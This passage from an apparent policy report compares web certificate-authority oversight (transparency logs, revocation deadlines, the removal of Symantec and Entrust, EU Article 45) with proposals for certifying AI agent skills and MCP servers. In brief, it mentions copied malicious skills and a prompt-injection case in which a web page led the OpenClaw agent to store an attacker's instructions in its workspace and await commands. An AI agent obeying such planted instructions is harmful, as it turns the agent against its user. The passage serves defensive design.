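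Publishers can watch this log for releases they didn't sign, which might mean somebody has taken over their account. But the log doesn't show whether anyone has examined the software. The attacker who copied Paperclip's skills could have signed them as getpaperclipai, and the entries would have looked normal. Paperclip's developers would have found them only by searching for names similar to their own.

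The log that Acharya and Gupta propose would hold MCP servers' signed records of their own tools. Its history could help expose a server that returned to an old version with a known flaw. It could also reveal one that expanded a tool's powers in steps that each looked minor. However, it too would record only the publisher's statements.

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a written policy and produces a signed record of the decision. The check runs inside a protected area of the processor. The project plans to anchor the records in a public log. If an approved tool later proved malicious, the records could help identify the agents that had used it. Siddique acknowledges that the hardware's guarantee "does not prove that the policy is the right policy".

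### What an entry should contain

A log of certifiers' approvals would need at least four pieces of information in each entry.

| Field | What it should say | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Release hash | The fingerprint of all the files in one exact release | Clients can tell whether they have the version that the certifier examined |
| Attestor | Who approved the release, and with which key | Certifiers can spot approvals they didn't give |
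| Scope | What the certifier checked and what it left out | Users won't mistake a name check for a safety review |
| Date | When the certifier gave the approval and when it expires | After a break-in, investigators can find the approvals from that period |

The log should also add its own timestamp, because a certifier could backdate an approval, as WoSign did with certificates. The scope should mention any outside pages or remote servers the extension depends on. An accurate entry for AIR's skill would have listed later changes to the documentation page as outside the approval's scope.

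### Who would watch the log

Such a log would probably be small enough for many organizations to read in full. If a million skills each had one update a week, and two certifiers approved every update, the log would gain about 286,000 entries a day. The main certificate logs were gaining about 6.3 million a day in 2018.

Certifiers should compare the log entries in their name with their own records every day. An entry they can't account for would suggest that someone had stolen a key or taken over a reviewer's account. Publishers could look for approvals of releases they didn't make. Client makers, security companies and rival certifiers could recheck a sample of approved extensions.

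The last of these tasks is the hardest. A domain owner knows which certificates it has requested, so it can recognize an unauthorized one without investigating the CA. The publisher of a malicious skill, however, wanted the approval and won't report it. The log shows only that the certifier approved the skill, so watchers would have to examine the skill itself to find out whether it deserved approval. They would need copies of the files as well as their hashes, and for many remote MCP servers they couldn't get the code.

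A log would still make it easier to judge certifiers by their results. When an extension turned out to be malicious, anyone could see who had approved it and check that certifier's other approvals, since the certifier couldn't quietly remove bad approvals from the log.

A list of approvals doesn't show refusals, so a publisher could apply to five certifiers and advertise only the approval from the most lenient. To prevent this, certifiers could log every request before starting the examination, and clients could reject any approval without an earlier request in the log. Watchers would see when a publisher had tried several certifiers for the same release. An unfinished request wouldn't prove the release was dangerous, since an honest publisher might have withdrawn the request. An attacker could also disguise repeated attempts by changing the files slightly and applying under another name.

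## Whether a bad approval can be withdrawn in time

A public log can help people find a bad approval, but it doesn't stop the extension from running. To stop it, the certifier has to withdraw its approval, and the withdrawal has to reach every client that relied on that approval. CAs and browser makers have struggled with both steps.

### How browsers find out about revoked certificates

Revoking a certificate doesn't change the copy on the website. That copy still has a valid signature and an expiry date in the future, so a browser needs newer information from somewhere else to reject it.

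The oldest source is the certificate revocation list (CRL). A CA puts the serial numbers of its revoked certificates in a file, signs it and publishes it at a set web address. The browser downloads the file and looks for the certificate's number. These files can get very long, so engineers developed the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser asks the CA's server about one certificate and gets a short signed answer. But the visitor has to wait for the answer, and the CA learns which site the visitor is opening. A website can avoid both problems by fetching the answer itself and sending it with the certificate, which is called stapling. *RITM* (2016) cites a study that found only 3% of certificates were on servers that did this.

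Sometimes the browser can't reach the CA. *TLS hardening* (2014) gives the example of a laptop on a Wi-Fi hotspot, which has to open a login page before it has internet access and so can't check that page's certificate. If browsers refused to connect whenever they couldn't complete the check, an outage at one large CA could also block all its customers' websites. Browsers that check online therefore usually connect anyway, a policy called soft fail. *F-PKI* (2021) quotes the Google engineer Adam Langley, who compared such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who can intercept someone's traffic can usually block the check too, so soft fail offers little protection against the people most likely to use a stolen certificate.

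Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to users in updates. Chrome's list is called CRLSets, and Firefox's, called OneCRL, mainly covers intermediate certificates. An attacker can't block a check against a list that the browser already has. But size limits how many revocations such a list can include. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites an older study in which CRLSets covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

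Mozilla's newer system, CRLite, compresses revocations from all the CAs that Firefox accepts into a file small enough to send to every user. This kind of compression would normally cause the browser to reject some good certificates. Mozilla prevents this by building the file from the Certificate Transparency logs and checking that it gives the right answer for every certificate in them.

Other software often doesn't check for revocation at all. The standard libraries of Python and Go don't by default, and neither does OpenSSL, which many other programs use for secure connections. An agent written in Python might keep connecting to a server whose certificate Firefox would reject. The CAs' common rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, notes that anyone relying on a certificate should check whether it has been revoked, but doesn't require them to.

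### The 24-hour and five-day deadlines

CAs themselves have strict deadlines for revocation.

| Deadline | Examples of what triggers it |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Someone else has the website's private key; the CA's check of the domain was unreliable; the customer asks |
| 5 days | The certificate contains false information; someone misused it; the CA broke another rule when issuing it |
| 7 days | The same kinds of problem in an intermediate certificate |

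The five-day limit relaxes an earlier rule that gave CAs 24 hours to revoke a certificate for any of the 15 problems on the list, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018). The deadlines still apply to many mistakes that are probably harmless, and those mistakes have caused some of the largest revocations.

On 29 February 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in the software that read domains' CAA records, which list the CAs that may issue certificates for a domain. If a request included ten domains whose records needed rechecking, the software checked one of them ten times. Let's Encrypt could therefore have issued a certificate for a domain whose owner had recently forbidden it. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) puts the number of affected certificates at about 3 million. Website owners replaced 1.7 million of them in less than 48 hours, and Let's Encrypt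 revoked the old ones. It also revoked 445 certificates for domains whose records forbade it to issue them. But it let the revocation deadline pass for more than a million others, because revoking them might have broken many websites. All its certificates lasted only 90 days, so the remaining ones would soon expire.

DigiCert's mistake in July 2024 was a missing underscore. Some customers had added DigiCert's random value to their domain's records as part of a name. The value should have started with an underscore so that it could never match a real domain name. DigiCert (2024) called the chance of a match practically negligible, but any fault in checking a domain triggered the 24-hour rule.

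The fault affected 83,267 website certificates. According to DigiCert's incident report, some customers thought the warning email was phishing, others said they never received it, and most had no software to replace certificates automatically. The German news site heise reported that a large telecommunications company had ordered extra Saturday shifts to replace several thousand certificates.

Alegeus, the customer that obtained a court order, runs websites where employees manage their health benefits. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus claimed that millions of people could lose access to their accounts and that a seven-day delay would do little harm. It also pointed out that DigiCert had caused the problem. A court in Utah granted the order less than four hours before the deadline.

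Alegeus had agreed to terms that let DigiCert revoke certificates when the industry's rules required it, but the court hadn't seen all the contract documents. The court's order protected only Alegeus, yet DigiCert delayed revocation for other customers too. It had planned to allow delays only in exceptional cases, but so many customers said their cases were exceptional that its staff couldn't review the claims in time. It finished revoking the certificates five days after notifying customers.

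In 2025, Microsoft missed a five-day deadline to revoke about 75 million certificates. Because of a typo, a policy document from July 2024 stated that the certificates lacked a technical setting that they had always had. Nothing was wrong with the certificates, but they had to be revoked because they didn't match the document. Microsoft PKI Services reported that this would create revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes. Some software couldn't process files that large and might have rejected certificates that had nothing to do with the mistake.

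Microsoft decided to revoke the certificates in batches from May to November. By August it had revoked 7.6 million, while another 36.9 million had expired before it got to them. One commenter compared the revocation to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual. Another asked whether Microsoft expected to remain a trusted CA.

### Safety against working websites

Customers like Alegeus have a reasonable complaint, because revoking a certificate can immediately cut people off from a hospital or a bank, while a missing underscore posed almost no danger. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that the revocations might disrupt websites and services.

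But letting CAs decide which mistakes are harmless would be risky. A CA wants to keep its customers, so it has an incentive to play down the danger. It may also be wrong, as DigiNotar was when it assumed it had revoked all the false certificates. And if customers could get extra time by going to court, the ones with the best lawyers would get the most, and the people who rely on the customers' websites would have no say. In DigiCert's case, Chrome's root programme team said that it had no authority to grant exceptions to the shared rules, but that the delay alone wouldn't be grounds for punishing DigiCert.

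One commenter argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone, to leave no time for a lawsuit, but that would also have broken thousands of websites without warning. A better solution is to make replacing certificates so routine that revoking them does little damage. Since December 2025 every CA has had to declare that it has a plan for mass revocation and tests that plan each year. Wilson (2025) proposed the rule in *VOTING PERIOD* because earlier incidents had shown that CAs weren't ready.

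There are signs of progress. Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA*, reports that in April 2026 the CA SSL.com handled the revocation of 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours. SSL.com's own *Compliance Update* (2026) described the problem as a breach of the rules, not a security issue. But customers without automatic replacement still struggle. In July 2026 the Greek CA HARICA had to revoke a month's worth of certificates. RWTH Aachen's *Urgent revocation of Harica SSL certificates* (2026) gave the German university's administrators about three days, including a weekend, to replace theirs. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) then told administrators in the Czech academic network that HARICA had found a second violation, so they also had to replace certificates they had just renewed.

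Small cases can be more dangerous. In August 2024 a researcher told emSign, eMudhra's certificate business, that the private keys for four certificates were exposed. Support staff sent the message to the wrong team, which delayed the response by 11 hours (naveen.ml, 2024, *emSign PKI Services*). emSign then spent most of another day trying to reach the customer, although it could have revoked the certificates without an answer. Revocation took 35 hours in total. Nobody reported any misuse, but a thief could have used the keys immediately, and revoking four certificates would have caused little disruption.

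### Revoking the signatures on programs

Withdrawing a code-signing certificate is harder because people keep using old programs. To keep those programs valid after the certificate expires, an independent service adds a signed timestamp showing when the developer signed each one. Windows then continues to accept all timestamped signatures after expiry, including those on malware.

When a CA revokes such a certificate, it has to choose the date from which signatures are no longer valid. Suppose it issues a certificate in January. The developer signs a program in March, a thief signs malware in May, and the developer signs an update in June. The CA learns about the theft in July.

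| Revocation takes effect from | March program | May malware | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Just before the malware in May | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| July | Valid | Valid | Valid |

Revoking from the January date, a "hard" revocation, is safest but causes problems for the developer's customers. The May date is a compromise, but it fails if the thief signed earlier malware that the CA doesn't know about. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) recommended hard revocation for this reason.

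*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) measured how well certificate authorities (CAs) set revocation dates for code-signing certificates. Of the 145,582 certificates collected, CAs had revoked 5,410. For about 83% of those, the CA set the revocation date later than the day it issued the certificate. Across the study's data, wrong revocation dates on 62 certificates left 402 malicious programs with valid signatures.

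CAs were also slow. On average, they revoked a certificate 171.4 days after malware signed with it was first detected. The median was only 38 days, so a few very long delays raised the average. The rules at the time gave CAs seven days to revoke a certificate after someone told them about the abuse. But Kim and colleagues counted from the first antivirus detection, and some CAs may have learned about the malware much later.

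Many stolen or fraudulent certificates probably escaped notice altogether. To estimate how many, the researchers borrowed a method for counting wild animals. If two sources find *a* and *b* certificates, and *c* appear in both, then the total is roughly

*a* × *b* / *c*

For example, if one source finds 100 certificates, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both, the estimate is 200. Kim and colleagues estimated that data from Symantec and VirusTotal together covered only about 36.5% of the certificates in use by malware. The true share may be lower, because security companies exchange samples, which increases the overlap.

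Windows' soft-fail policy made the problem worse. The researchers found 788 certificates that didn't say where to check for revocation, and Windows still treated programs signed with them as trusted.

A newer study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this hasn't improved much. It examined 11,797 malware-signing certificates from public CAs and found that the CAs had revoked 17.56% of them. Among revoked certificates whose malware had timestamps, nearly a quarter had the wrong revocation date.

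Some certificates can no longer be revoked. Windows requires the intermediate that issued a certificate to sign its revocation notice. Once the intermediate has expired, the CA may have destroyed its key or gone out of business. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates they checked met the conditions. Malware signed with one of them and timestamped could keep a valid signature indefinitely.

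### Shorter certificate lifetimes

Because revocation is unreliable, browser makers and CAs have agreed to make website certificates expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with the votes of 25 CAs and all four participating browser makers. Five CAs abstained and none voted against. The ballot argues that revocation lists and online checks don't protect users adequately, while software enforces expiry dates very reliably.

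Suppose a thief steals a website's key at a random moment in its certificate's life and nobody checks for revocation. If the certificate lasts *L* days, the thief can use it for *L*/2 days on average before it expires.

| When the CA issues the certificate | Maximum lifetime | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
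| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last 160 hours, or a little over six days, which would bring the average down to about three days. The rules no longer require CAs to revoke certificates this short-lived.

These averages are too optimistic for some attacks. Someone who tricks a CA into issuing a false certificate can use it for its full lifetime. A thief who still has access to the server can copy each new key. If a website renews its certificate without changing the key, the stolen key will work with the new certificate.

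Short lifetimes also make websites more dependent on their CAs. A website whose certificate lasts six days could stop working if its CA had a long outage. Replacing certificates by hand every few weeks would be impractical, so almost everyone will need to automate the process. Microsoft estimated in 2025 that customers responsible for about 35% of its certificates would need 6 to 18 months to adapt to shorter lifetimes.

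Code-signing certificate lifetimes are getting shorter too. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum from 39 months to 460 days, starting in March 2026. This gives someone who steals a signing key less time to sign new malware, but it does nothing about malware that already has a timestamp.

### Withdrawing an extension that people have installed

Registries can remove a malicious extension quickly, but this only stops new installations, as happened with the copied Paperclip skills.

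ClawHub's daily rescans have the same limit. In February 2026, ClawHub began checking every active skill each day in case a harmless one had turned malicious, according to The Hacker News. ClawHub blocks downloads of any skill it finds malicious, but people who already have the skill would be protected only if their clients received the result and acted on it.

Clients could do this in much the same way as browsers use CRLSets. The client maker would send out a signed list of withdrawn releases, and the client would check it before loading an extension. The list could be complete, because it would be much shorter than the lists for websites. If 2% of a million skills were malicious, and each needed a 32-byte hash, the list would take up

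20,000 × 32 = 640,000 bytes

Even with ten bad releases of each skill, the list would be 6.4 megabytes, about a hundredth the size of the lists that Microsoft feared.

Copies are harder to deal with. Attackers often republish malicious skills under slightly different names, and changing a single character in a skill gives it a new hash, so somebody has to keep searching for similar skills and adding them to the list. People may also have copied a skill into their own projects, where the client might not recognize it as an extension.

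Switching off an extension doesn't undo what it has done. The user still has to change any passwords it stole. The extension may also have left instructions for the agent. In one attack that The Hacker News describes, a malicious web page led OpenClaw to add an attacker's instructions to a file in its workspace, then wait for further commands. A skill could do the same, so a client that disables one should also help the user look for changes to the agent's memory and settings.

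Remote disabling gives the client maker a lot of power, and mistakes could do a lot of damage. Scanners raise so many false alarms that a scanner's result alone shouldn't be enough to switch off an extension on thousands of machines. A company might also want to keep using an extension while it investigates. The client could let administrators, but not the agent itself, override the block.

Sudden withdrawal can also break other people's work. In March 2016 a developer removed left-pad, a package of 11 lines, from npm. Many other projects depended on it, directly or indirectly, and their developers couldn't build them until npm restored it a few hours later. Withdrawing a popular MCP server could stop every agent that uses it to process invoices or answer customers, possibly halfway through a task.

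Certifiers could reduce the damage by deciding in advance how to treat different problems. DigiCert tried to sort urgent cases from ordinary ones during an emergency and ran out of time. A sensible set of rules might look like this:

| Problem | What the client does |
|---|---|
| The extension steals data or gives an outsider control | Disables it at once |
| It has a serious flaw, but nobody has attacked it yet | Blocks the risky functions and offers a fixed version |
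| The certifier made a paperwork mistake | Keeps it running for a set period while the certifier checks it again |

Expiring attestations would help clients that miss the list. If each attestation lasted a week and the withdrawal came at a random moment in that week, a client that never received the notice would accept the bad extension for an average of 3.5 days after the withdrawal. With year-long attestations, like AIUC-1's certificates, the average would be about six months. Expiry also avoids the problem of ghost certificates, because the certifier doesn't have to do anything to end an approval.

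Short-lived attestations work less well for extensions than short-lived certificates do for websites when nobody has noticed the problem. A website that replaces its key when it renews its certificate shuts out anyone who stole the old key, even if the theft was never discovered. A certifier that renews its approval of a malicious skill without re-examining it gives the attacker another week, but re-examining every skill at each renewal takes a lot of work. Certifiers could renew automatically while an extension stays the same and nobody has reported a problem, and examine a random sample more closely.

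Certifiers have one advantage over CAs that issue certificates to software publishers. If each attestation covers one exact release, a certifier can withdraw its approval of a malicious release without affecting legitimate ones or having to guess when a publisher's key was stolen. It would face the code-signing problem only if someone stole its own signing key, and would then need the public log's timestamps to tell which approvals came before the theft.

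Client makers would still have to decide what happens when a client can't get a recent list. Refusing to run anything would let an attacker disable an agent by blocking its updates, but ignoring the failure would repeat the browsers' soft-fail mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep using the last list for a day or two, then stop only the extensions that can run commands, send money or read private files.

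## Who can expel a certifier, and on what grounds

If a certifier keeps issuing bad approvals, withdrawing them one at a time is not enough, and someone has to decide whether to stop accepting the certifier altogether. On the web, browser makers decide this through their root programmes. They have removed some of the largest CAs, and they have become much better at doing it without breaking websites. But critics object to a few private companies having this power.

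### The Forum's rules and the browsers' own

CAs have to follow two sets of rules. The first is the Baseline Requirements, which the CA/Browser Forum changes by ballot. A ballot needs the support of at least two-thirds of the CAs that vote and more than half of the browser makers that vote, so either group can block a change.

In September 2019 the CAs blocked a proposal from Ryan Sleevi of Google to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to about a year. According to The SSL Store's *SSL Certificates*, this was the second time the idea had failed. Despite the vote, Apple announced a few months later that Safari would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days. CAs had to comply, because few website owners would buy a certificate that didn't work on an iPhone.

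The second set of rules is each browser maker's own policy on which CAs enter and leave its root store. The Forum has no authority over these decisions. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025), Google adds and removes roots "at its sole discretion". The main test in its current policy (version 1.8, February 2026) is whether a CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Google measures value mainly by use, such as how many working websites have the CA's certificates and how often Chrome relies on them. A small CA poses much the same risk as a large one, since either can sign for any domain, so a CA with few customers will find the test harder to pass.

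Other browser makers have similar tests. Microsoft wants CAs to offer "broad value to Windows customers and the internet community", as Unmitigated Risk notes. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* lists warning signs that count against a CA when several occur together, such as giving a post office box as its address. Mozilla weighs the CA's risk against its value. *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement* adds that a CA can lose its place just for ignoring Mozilla's messages or sending its yearly audit too late.

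The root programmes share the Common CA Database, where CAs file their certificates, policies and audits. The programmes also rely on the public incident reports in Mozilla's tracker. When Google judges an incident, it mainly considers whether the CA has explained the problem fully enough for others to learn from it, and whether the CA is fixing the cause.

Since June 2026 Google has required each root in its store to serve only websites. The root of the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional also covered seven intermediates for other purposes, such as logging in with a smart card, though none of them had issued a website certificate (clopez, 2026, *Firmaprofesional*). Google had twice sent the CA a draft of its policy for comment and got no reply. Both times, the CA later confirmed that it had read the final version and intended to comply. According to its report, the CA had planned to separate its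 services but hadn't tied the plan to Google's deadline. The report also includes a timeline to the minute and a list of tasks with due dates. On 10 July Google told Firmaprofesional that Chrome would stop accepting its new certificates after 30 September. The CA didn't contest this and moved its website business to DigiCert.

### Symantec, Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

In March 2017, Google proposed removing Symantec, then one of the three largest CAs. Symantec had let outside companies check applicants on its behalf, a practice Comodo gave up after its 2011 break-in. SSLMate lists this outsourcing among the reasons for Symantec's removal. Google concluded that Symantec hadn't supervised these companies properly, and it no longer trusted Symantec's account of its own mistakes, which had already proved incomplete in 2015.

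Removing Symantec's roots at once would have broken millions of websites, so Google did it in stages. DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business and began issuing replacements from its own systems in December 2017. In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Google began requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued. It stopped accepting the rest in October 2018. Even with this much notice, many popular websites hadn't replaced their certificates, and Mozilla postponed its own last stage.

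Entrust's case began when it left out a web address that the rules for extended-validation certificates required. Mozilla wrote that the problems "were relatively minor initially" but that Entrust had made them much worse. Entrust misread the rules, knowingly kept issuing faulty certificates and then failed to fix the problems on time. It had also broken earlier promises to improve. Google announced Entrust's removal in June 2024, and Mozilla and Apple followed with their own cut-off dates.

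Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock lost their places in 2025 for similar reasons. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of rule-breaking, broken promises and no measurable progress. Google didn't accuse either company of issuing a certificate to an attacker. The announcement doesn't list specific incidents, so checking Google's judgement means reading the CAs' reports in the public tracker. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* argues that breaking a promise to fix something is perhaps the worst sign, because it shows that the CA doesn't take the root programmes seriously.

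| CA | When Google gave notice | When Chrome stopped accepting new certificates | What happened to older ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | March 2017 (first proposal) | After 1 December 2017 | Chrome rejected them in April and October 2018 |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | After 11 November 2024 | They worked until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | After 31 July 2025 | They worked until they expired |

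The Entrust dates also appear in *CA Distrust Events*, a guide for companies that have to change CAs. Customers of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock had just 62 days before the cut-off, but only those who needed a new certificate had to act by then.

### Cutting off only new certificates

*How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains the method that Google used for Entrust:

1. Google sets a cut-off date for the CA's root.
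2. When Chrome meets a certificate from that CA, it looks at the signed timestamps from the Certificate Transparency logs.
3. Chrome accepts the certificate if at least one timestamp is from before the cut-off.
4. Once all the older certificates have expired, Google removes the root.

The CA can't get around this by backdating certificates, as WoSign did, because the timestamps come from the logs. Customers can switch CAs when their certificates come up for renewal. Those who haven't heard the news will find out then, since the CA presumably won't sell them a certificate that browsers reject.

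Google couldn't have done this with Symantec in 2017, because many of Symantec's certificates weren't in the logs and some had years left to run. Shorter certificate lifetimes, which CAs resisted in 2019, also make removal easier. When the maximum lifetime falls to 47 days in 2029, a browser maker will be able to remove a root completely about seven weeks after the cut-off.

Chrome's users saw no unexpected warnings when Entrust was removed, according to *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors*, although SSLMate had predicted that the removal would be more disruptive than intended. Wilson (2026) announced in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* that Mozilla would not stop accepting two Entrust roots for websites until 17 months after Chrome's cut-off.

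Rejecting only the certificates issued after a cut-off date works well when a CA is badly run but its existing certificates are sound. It can also work after a break-in if investigators know when the attacker got in, because browser makers can set the cut-off just before that. Otherwise they have to reject the older certificates too, as they did with DigiNotar's and eMudhra's.

Software that copies a browser's list of trusted roots may not be able to copy the dates that limit that trust. Several Linux distributions take their root store from Mozilla, but their format can only mark a root as trusted or untrusted. Debian and Ubuntu removed Symantec's roots, then restored them after the removal caused problems, so their users were again trusting a CA that Mozilla had partly expelled.

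### How often it happens

Hurst estimates in Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust* that browsers distrust a CA about every 1.23 years. He doesn't show his calculation, and the 14 cases he lists from 2011 to 2024 average about one a year. The result also depends on what counts as a case. Hurst treats WoSign and StartCom as one, and he includes ANSSI, a French government agency, although Google blocked only an intermediate certificate under the agency's root.

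A later count, Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, covers 16 removals and finds that 14 involved failures to follow the rules or deal with problems properly. In ten cases the CA already had a documented pattern of incidents. The median time from first incident to removal was 3.2 years.

Hurst concludes that removals are largely predictable. This may be true, but the figures for expelled CAs alone can't show it. Many CAs with long incident records are still in the root stores, so a fair test would compare them with the expelled CAs. Hurst also sells software that tracks CAs' compliance, and would benefit if people thought the warning signs were easy to measure.

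The same data suggests that root programmes have to find many of the problems. They found 52% of the 1,690 incidents reported between 2014 and 2025, while CAs found only 9%. But root programmes share the work unevenly. Microsoft, which accepts 346 roots, had no recorded comments on any of the incidents. Mozilla took part in discussing 79% of incidents in 2017 and 8% in 2025, when Google's Chrome team took part in 18%.

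### Objections to the browser makers' power

The browser makers wrote these rules, and some of them compete with the CAs the rules govern. Google runs a CA, Google Trust Services, which offers free certificates. A market-share comparison on the same page as Unmitigated Risk's *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal* ranks Google's CA second by number of certificates and first by how often Firefox relies on it. Chrome has about 78% of the browser market by Hurst's figures. When Google expels a CA, that CA's customers have to go elsewhere, and some may go to Google.

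Google's treatment of Symantec gave critics a specific example. Google and Apple each ran intermediates under Symantec's roots, and the removal plan exempted them. The exemption had a reasonable explanation, since the two companies ran these intermediates independently and had them audited separately, but Google had still decided to make an exception for its own certificates.

Ordinary policy changes can also push CAs out. From March 2027 Google will require every CA in its store to let customers get and renew certificates automatically. The rule is good for security, but it suits large CAs that have already built the software, including Google's own CA. Firmaprofesional's departure was good for DigiCert, and each such departure leaves the web relying on fewer companies.

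Another complaint is that expulsion is too blunt. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, by a former CA engineer, argues that root programmes should try other steps first. It points to an incident in which Let's Encrypt didn't revoke certificates that it should have. Afterwards Let's Encrypt helped create a way for CAs to tell websites' software to renew early, which benefited everyone. Removing Let's Encrypt would have achieved much less. Google's policy does allow milder measures, such as an extra audit or limits on which certificates Chrome accepts, but it doesn't set out when a CA can expect these rather than expulsion.

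Browser makers reply that they consult CAs more than critics suggest. According to the Chrome Root Program's *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025), 19 CAs sent 98 comments on a draft of version 1.6, and Google made changes and asked for a second round of comments. The program's *Moving Forward, Together* reports that Google had planned to retire each root after seven years, but extended this to 15 after hearing from CAs and studying the data.

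They also point out that CAs work for the people who run websites, so someone else has to act for the people who visit them. The web has users everywhere, which makes it hard for governments to fill that role, even if they might seem a more legitimate choice. *WebPKI and governance of Trust* (2023), a study of the CA/Browser Forum, notes that countries are reluctant to give up authority over security or share sensitive information, and treats the Forum as a case of private companies supplying a public good instead.

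This reply is stronger in some cases than in others. Google, Mozilla and Apple reached the same conclusion about Entrust from public reports, and Mozilla doesn't sell certificates, so it is hard to argue that Google was just getting rid of a competitor. A removal that only Google supported, on grounds it hadn't explained in detail, would be easier to challenge. A CA that thinks Google has treated it unfairly has no independent body within the system to appeal to.

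### The EU's Article 45

In 2021 the European Commission proposed limiting this power by changing the EU's law on electronic identification. Article 45 would require browsers to recognize qualified website certificates, which come from CAs that EU governments supervise, and to show visitors the identity of the person or company behind the site. Supporters wanted people to know who they were dealing with. They also thought public authorities, rather than a few American companies, should decide whether a European CA was fit to operate.

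Browser makers and hundreds of security researchers objected because they feared that browsers would have to accept any CA that a member state approved, even one that browser makers would otherwise remove. A government could then order a CA to issue false certificates and use them to read people's traffic, and browsers couldn't easily stop it. The ANSSI case made this fear harder to dismiss, because an intermediate certificate under the French agency's root had ended up in a device that inspected encrypted traffic.

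Hurst later made a similar argument about Microsoft's acceptance of Fina, the CA that issued unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1. Unmitigated Risk warned that regulation could require every browser to trust a CA because one company had chosen to.

The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, kept the obligation but added an exception. Browser makers can't impose extra mandatory requirements on qualified certificates, but they may act against particular certificates if they have "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity. They then have to explain their actions in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's owner. The supervisor investigates and, if it decides the certificates should stay qualified, asks the browser maker to end its measures.

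The law's introduction goes further in the browsers' favour, stating that the obligation doesn't affect their freedom to protect web traffic and check domains however they think best. An introduction helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so there is still room for argument. For example, Entrust's late revocations and poor reports would be hard to describe as a security breach. In its notice about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, which is based in the EU, Google described their behaviour as "a loss of integrity". This matches the wording of the exception, but it may be a coincidence, since Google didn't mention the law.

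European technical standards offer a way to avoid the conflict with two certificates. An ordinary one, from a CA that the browser maker has accepted, secures the connection, and a separate qualified one identifies the site's operator to the visitor. The browser maker can then stop accepting a CA for securing connections while still recognizing it for identifying operators. The same split could work for agent extensions. A law could require clients to display a government-approved certifier's statement about who published an extension, but let them decide whether to run the extension.

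### Who could do this for agent extensions

Client makers already have the main power they would need to expel a certifier. Anthropic can decide whose approvals Claude accepts, just as Google decides which certificate authorities Chrome trusts. Client makers also share browser makers' conflict of interest, and theirs is stronger because they approve extensions themselves. If Anthropic's own reviewers performed badly, Anthropic would have to stop Claude from accepting their approvals.

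Client makers would also duplicate a lot of work if each had to oversee certifiers alone. Few of the smaller platforms could investigate a certifier properly. Most would probably copy a larger company's list or leave others to question certifiers, as Microsoft does with CAs' incident reports.

The obvious candidate for a shared body is the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded in December 2025. It now hosts ten projects, including the Model Context Protocol and Agent Skills (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and had 305 member organizations in October 2026. One of the newest members is Vercel, whose skills.sh registry carried the copied Paperclip skills.

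Its powers are modest. Anthropic gave it the Agent Skills name and logo, the project's GitHub organization and its web domain. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals, and Jones describes a technical steering committee from several companies that guides its direction. They can change what a valid skill looks like, but nothing in these announcements gives them the power to accept or expel certifiers, investigate a bad approval, or make a client reject anything. People can also use the standard without joining.

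The Agent Skills name and logo could give the Agentic AI Foundation some influence. The Linux Foundation already does this with Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Companies may call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only if it passes a set of tests. The Agentic AI Foundation could similarly require clients that advertise support for Agent Skills to check approvals in an agreed way, but a company could drop the logo and keep running skills.

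Dividing the work as the web does would make more sense. The foundation could write common rules, run a shared database of certifiers and host a public incident tracker, much like the CA/Browser Forum and the shared tools that root programmes use. Each client maker would still decide which certifiers to accept, and would publish its reasons. This would keep one committee's mistake from affecting every agent, and would avoid asking competitors to agree on whom to exclude, which could create problems under competition law.

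A client maker that issues its own approvals should have to file incident reports in the same tracker. Anthropic couldn't easily ignore its own failures if OpenAI and Google could read about them and reject its approvals.

### Before a certifier grows too large to remove

Expelling a certifier of extensions would be harder than expelling a CA in one important way, because the extensions it certified would need new examinations. A website that loses its CA can get a new certificate within minutes because software checks its domain.

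Suppose a certifier has approved 30% of a million skills and clients decide to stop accepting it. If another certifier needs half an hour to examine each skill, replacing the approvals would take

300,000 × 0.5 = 150,000 hours

Chunghwa Telecom's customers had 62 days, 44 of them working days. Finishing in that time would take more than 400 people working full-time.

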